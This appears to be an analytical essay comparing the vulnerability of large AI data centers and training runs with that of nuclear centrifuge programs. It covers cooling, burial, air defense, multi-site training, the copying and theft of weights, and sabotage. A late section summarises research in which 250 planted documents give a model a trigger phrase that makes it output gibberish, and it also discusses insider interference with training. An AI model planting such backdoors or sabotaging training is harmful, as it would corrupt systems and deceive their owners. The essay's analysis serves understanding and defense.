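According to Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a data center uses about 5,000 watts per square meter, half as much as a gaseous diffusion plant but about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant. In power density, an AI data center is therefore much more like China's old gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou than Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz.

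If a site is cooled by air that warms by 10°C on its way through, removing 100 MW of heat takes about 8,300 cubic meters of air a second. Even at 10 meters a second, that flow would need about 28 intake tunnels, each with a cross-section of 30 square meters, and as many exhaust tunnels. Water carries far more heat by volume, so about 2.4 cubic meters a second would be enough, which fits in one large pipe. But the water then has to release its heat to the air, a river or the sea.

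Storing the heat inside the mountain does not work for long. A single day's heat would warm about 100,000 cubic meters of water, or some 40 Olympic swimming pools, by 20°C. A buried data center therefore still needs a lot of equipment outside, where an attacker can see and hit it. The Fordow plant produced far less heat, and its ventilation shafts were still a weakness.

Chips have one advantage over the centrifuges at Natanz. A sudden power cut usually just stops chips, and they can restart when the power returns.

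Some companies already run data centers underground. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway occupies a former mine beside a fjord and uses seawater for cooling. Its operator claims in its marketing that the mine could hold more than 200 MW. Such sites offer security and cheap cooling, but they might not survive modern penetrating weapons.

The most ambitious plan is in the UAE, where the Emirati company G42 is leading work on a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains, according to a Reuters report based on interviews with six unnamed people (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling were also likely. Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to approval or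 how it would affect costs. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience.

### Years of digging and short-lived chips

Iran began building Pickaxe Mountain in 2020 and was still working on it six years later. Fordow took more than five years from the start of its second phase of construction to its first enriched uranium. Nvidia, by contrast, releases a new generation of chips every year or two. Epoch AI expects compute per megawatt at Omaha to rise by a factor of about 2.7 between 2026 and 2028. If that pace held for six years, chips bought when digging began would do about a twentieth as much computing per megawatt as the newest chips when it ended.

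A sensible builder would buy the chips last, and the finished hall could hold many generations of them. The main drawback of building underground is the delay. If a surface site takes two years and a tunnelled one takes six, the surface site opens four years earlier, and four years is most of the working life of its first chips. For a state that thinks it is in a close race, that delay may be worse than the risk of being bombed. Using an existing mine would save much of the digging, as it did for the Germans at Mittelwerk.

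Money is probably a smaller obstacle. The first gigawatt of the UAE campus costs about $30 billion, or about $3 billion per 100 MW, and much of that goes on chips and electrical equipment. If the shell of a data center accounted for 5% of the total (an invented share), and building it underground cost thirteen times as much, as it did for Messerschmitt, the total cost would rise by 60%. That is a lot for a company with competitors, but a government that feared an attack might pay it.

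### Defending a site from the air

EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) describes protection that costs far less than interceptor missiles, such as nets to catch drones and jamming to throw them off course. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who before the war had opposed building American AI data centers in the Gulf, told EnterpriseAM that hardening is possible but makes the economics "much more challenging, or at least more uncertain".

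Air defense adds proportionally less to the cost of a large site. An American Patriot battery with its missiles costs a little over $1 billion. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a 5-gigawatt campus costs $150 billion, so if defending one site costs $1 billion, air defense adds less than 1%. Splitting the same capacity among 25 sites and defending each of them adds about 17%. The UAE is considering both dispersal and air defense, and each makes the other more expensive.

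Cheap drones also favor the attacker. Estimates for Iran's Shahed drones usually run from $20,000 to $50,000 each, while the newest Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Ukraine has developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, which may change this balance. Even then, if defenders have a 90% chance of stopping each drone, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 reaches the site. If they have a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance is still 18%. The AWS case suggests that one or two hits can close a building for months, and a great power would have much bigger weapons.

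Iran's threats also show that secrecy adds little protection for a site this large. In April 2026 its armed forces published a video with a map purportedly showing the first phase of the UAE campus, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was correct.

So far these risks have not stopped construction. EnterpriseAM reported in October that work had generally continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf, and that Microsoft had announced further investment. But the boards of several foreign developers had become more cautious about new commitments. According to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), the damaged Amazon sites were still offline in mid-September.

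### Training one model at several sites

Four of Reuters' sources said the UAE campus would probably become a network of data centers around the country. KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* notes that separate sites are harder to use as one supercomputer.

In a training run, thousands of chips work on the same model at once. Each group of chips processes different text and computes how the weights should change. The groups then combine their changes so that they all start the next step with the same weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, the changes amount to 2 terabytes. A step may take around ten seconds, so sending the changes once per step requires a link of at least 1.6 terabits a second, about a thousand times faster than a very good home connection.

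The groups can combine their changes much less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the link in the example needs only 3.2 gigabits a second. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. In 2025, Google researchers reported that this penalty shrank as models grew, in experiments with models of up to 10 billion weights.

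The largest public tests of training across separate sites are still small. In March 2026 a group described Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, by the usual rule of six per weight per token. A single 10 MW site could do that many in about a day and a half. The following month, Google DeepMind reported training a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

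Companies with private fiber can work at a much larger scale. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, one of its leading models at the time, says the company trained it on several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data center. The chips combined their updates to the model at every training step. Google did not give the distance between the data centers. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had linked new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work on the same jobs, but it has not published results that let outsiders judge how well this works. Epoch AI estimated that year that a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about two dozen sites.

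Distance is therefore becoming less of a barrier for companies that can pay for the links. But nobody has publicly shown that the low-bandwidth methods work for the largest models. A state planning for war would also have to consider that an enemy might cut its fiber cables, not just bomb its buildings.

Running a finished model is much easier to spread across sites than training is. Each request needs only one copy of the model, and the chips serving one customer don't need to communicate with those serving another. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, with more needed for working space. If an owner runs copies at four sites of equal size and loses one, three-quarters of the capacity remains.

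Some newer kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, share this advantage. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Different sites can generate the attempts separately and send back only text. Prime Intellect, an American startup, used this approach in 2025 to train a 32-billion-weight model on computers around the world. A project becomes easier to spread across sites as more of its compute goes into generating attempts.

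### Losing one site of four

Suppose four equal sites share a training run that would take 100 days, and an attacker destroys one of them at the end of day 60. The delay depends on whether the software can continue the run on the other three sites and, if it can't, on how old the last saved copy is.

| After the loss of one site | Run finishes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues at once on three sites | Day 113 | 13 days |
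| Engineers take a week to restart it on three, from a copy one day old | Day 122 | 22 days |
| The same, but the newest surviving copy is 20 days old | Day 147 | 47 days |
| The run needs all four sites, and replacing the lost one takes 180 days (copy one day old) | Day 281 | 181 days |

A recent saved copy makes restarting fairly easy. Depending on all four sites is far worse, because the run is then a series system of the kind Hausken studied, which fails if any one site is lost. If each site independently has a 20% chance of being destroyed during the run, there is a 59% chance of losing at least one. A project that splits its training this way and can't continue on fewer sites is more fragile than one at a single site with the same 20% risk.

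Some evidence suggests that training can continue after a loss of chips. The Gemini 2.5 report says that when part of a chip group failed, the software dropped it within tens of seconds and training ran at about 97% of normal speed while the failed part recovered. Those were ordinary hardware faults, and it would be much harder to keep training after losing a quarter of the chips at once, along with a building's network equipment and perhaps its engineers.

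Rebuilding a site could take from a few months to more than a year. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had put 100,000 Nvidia chips into a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, but it already had the chips on order and was not under attack. A source quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant expected Yandex to need up to six months to replace its damaged equipment, and AWS had already taken longer than that in the Gulf.

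### Copying the weights

An attacker who destroys a data center takes away compute and time, but the model can survive on a disk elsewhere. The weights of a trillion-weight model fit on a portable hard drive. A saved copy of an unfinished run is several times larger because it includes other numbers the training software needs, but even 14 terabytes would take only about 19 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

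Iran's 60% enriched uranium is partly comparable to saved model weights. It preserved most of the enrichment work after the plants had stopped, much as a copy of the weights saved on day 60 preserves 60 days of training. But Iran had a fixed 441 kilograms, so dividing the uranium among more hiding places left less in each, whereas every copy of the weights is complete.

Once training has finished and copies exist elsewhere, bombing the data center cannot take the model away from its owner, who can rent or borrow a few dozen chips and run it again. Bombing can still limit how many copies the owner runs at once, which may matter most if the danger comes from a very large number of AI workers. If the danger comes from one particular ability, such as designing a weapon, the attacker has to act before training ends.

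Owners still have to make the copies. The Bahraini customers who lost their data in 2026 could have stored it elsewhere but had not. Some datasets are also much larger than model weights and take longer to move. The 15 petabytes that AWS holds for Ukraine would take two weeks to transfer over the same 100-gigabit link.

More copies also give thieves more opportunities. Suppose each copy has a 20% chance of being destroyed in a war and a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and that all these events are independent.

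| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance that somebody steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 million | 18% |

After the first few copies of the weights, each additional copy adds almost no protection against bombing but increases the risk of theft. An encrypted copy in a vault, with the key stored elsewhere, is a much smaller risk than a copy on servers that answer customers, because those servers have to read the weights to use them. A project that spreads its work over many sites for protection needs usable weights at every site. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker might try to steal weights, several of which involve bribing or coercing staff.

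Theft may also change whether a rival wants to attack at all. A government that has stolen a copy of an AI model no longer faces a monopoly, although the original owner probably has more chips to run it on.

### Sabotage by computer

Burying a data center or guarding it with interceptors cannot stop a cyberattack, as Stuxnet showed at Natanz. Supporters of MAIM expect rivals to try this kind of sabotage before bombing anything.

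At least one insider has already disrupted AI training. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. The company said that reports that the interference had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. A foreign intelligence service that recruited an employee could presumably do more damage than an intern.

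An attacker might also tamper with a model's training data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. The number needed was nearly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the bigger models were trained on far more text. Making a model produce gibberish is much easier than subtly making it worse at research, so the experiment shows only that a small amount of bad data can have some effect.

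The longer sabotage goes unnoticed, the further it sets a training run back. In the four-site example, suppose somebody begins corrupting the run on day 30 and the engineers find out on day 60. They have to go back to the copy from day 30, so even if they fix the problem immediately, the run finishes on day 130. That is 30 days late, compared with 13 when a bomb destroyed a quarter of the hardware and training carried on. The engineers may also have trouble deciding which saved copies they can trust. If they deleted the older ones to save space, they have to start again from the beginning.

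Spreading the work over several sites offers little protection against cyber sabotage, because every site runs the same software and accepts changes from the others. The links between sites also give an intruder more ways in. Cutting the project off from outside networks would help, but then it could not serve customers from the same machines or easily rent extra chips. However, the attacker cannot confirm the damage from photographs, as it could after a bombing, and may never know whether the sabotage worked. A government that feels it has run out of time might bomb the data center instead.

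### Centrifuge programs and AI projects compared

The AI column describes a project that needs at least one very large data center. A small project, or one that only runs a finished model, is closer in visibility to the centrifuge column.

| | Centrifuge program | Large AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A small plant can look like an ordinary building; tunnelling reveals a buried one, though often not its purpose | Buildings, power and cooling make the site easy to find; outsiders may not know what its chips are doing |
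| Burial | Practical but slow; entrances, shafts and power supply stay vulnerable | Possible for the chips, but the heat has to come out, and digging can take most of a chip's working life |
| Duplication | A second plant is expensive; the owner can divide its uranium but not copy it | A second data center is expensive; copying weights takes minutes, and each copy adds a risk of theft |
| Rebuilding time | Months for a few hundred centrifuges, years for plants like Natanz and Fordow | Perhaps four months to a year in peacetime if chips are available; longer under repeated attack |
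| What survives a strike | Uranium stored elsewhere, spare centrifuges and surviving experts | Weights and software stored elsewhere, chips at other sites and surviving experts |
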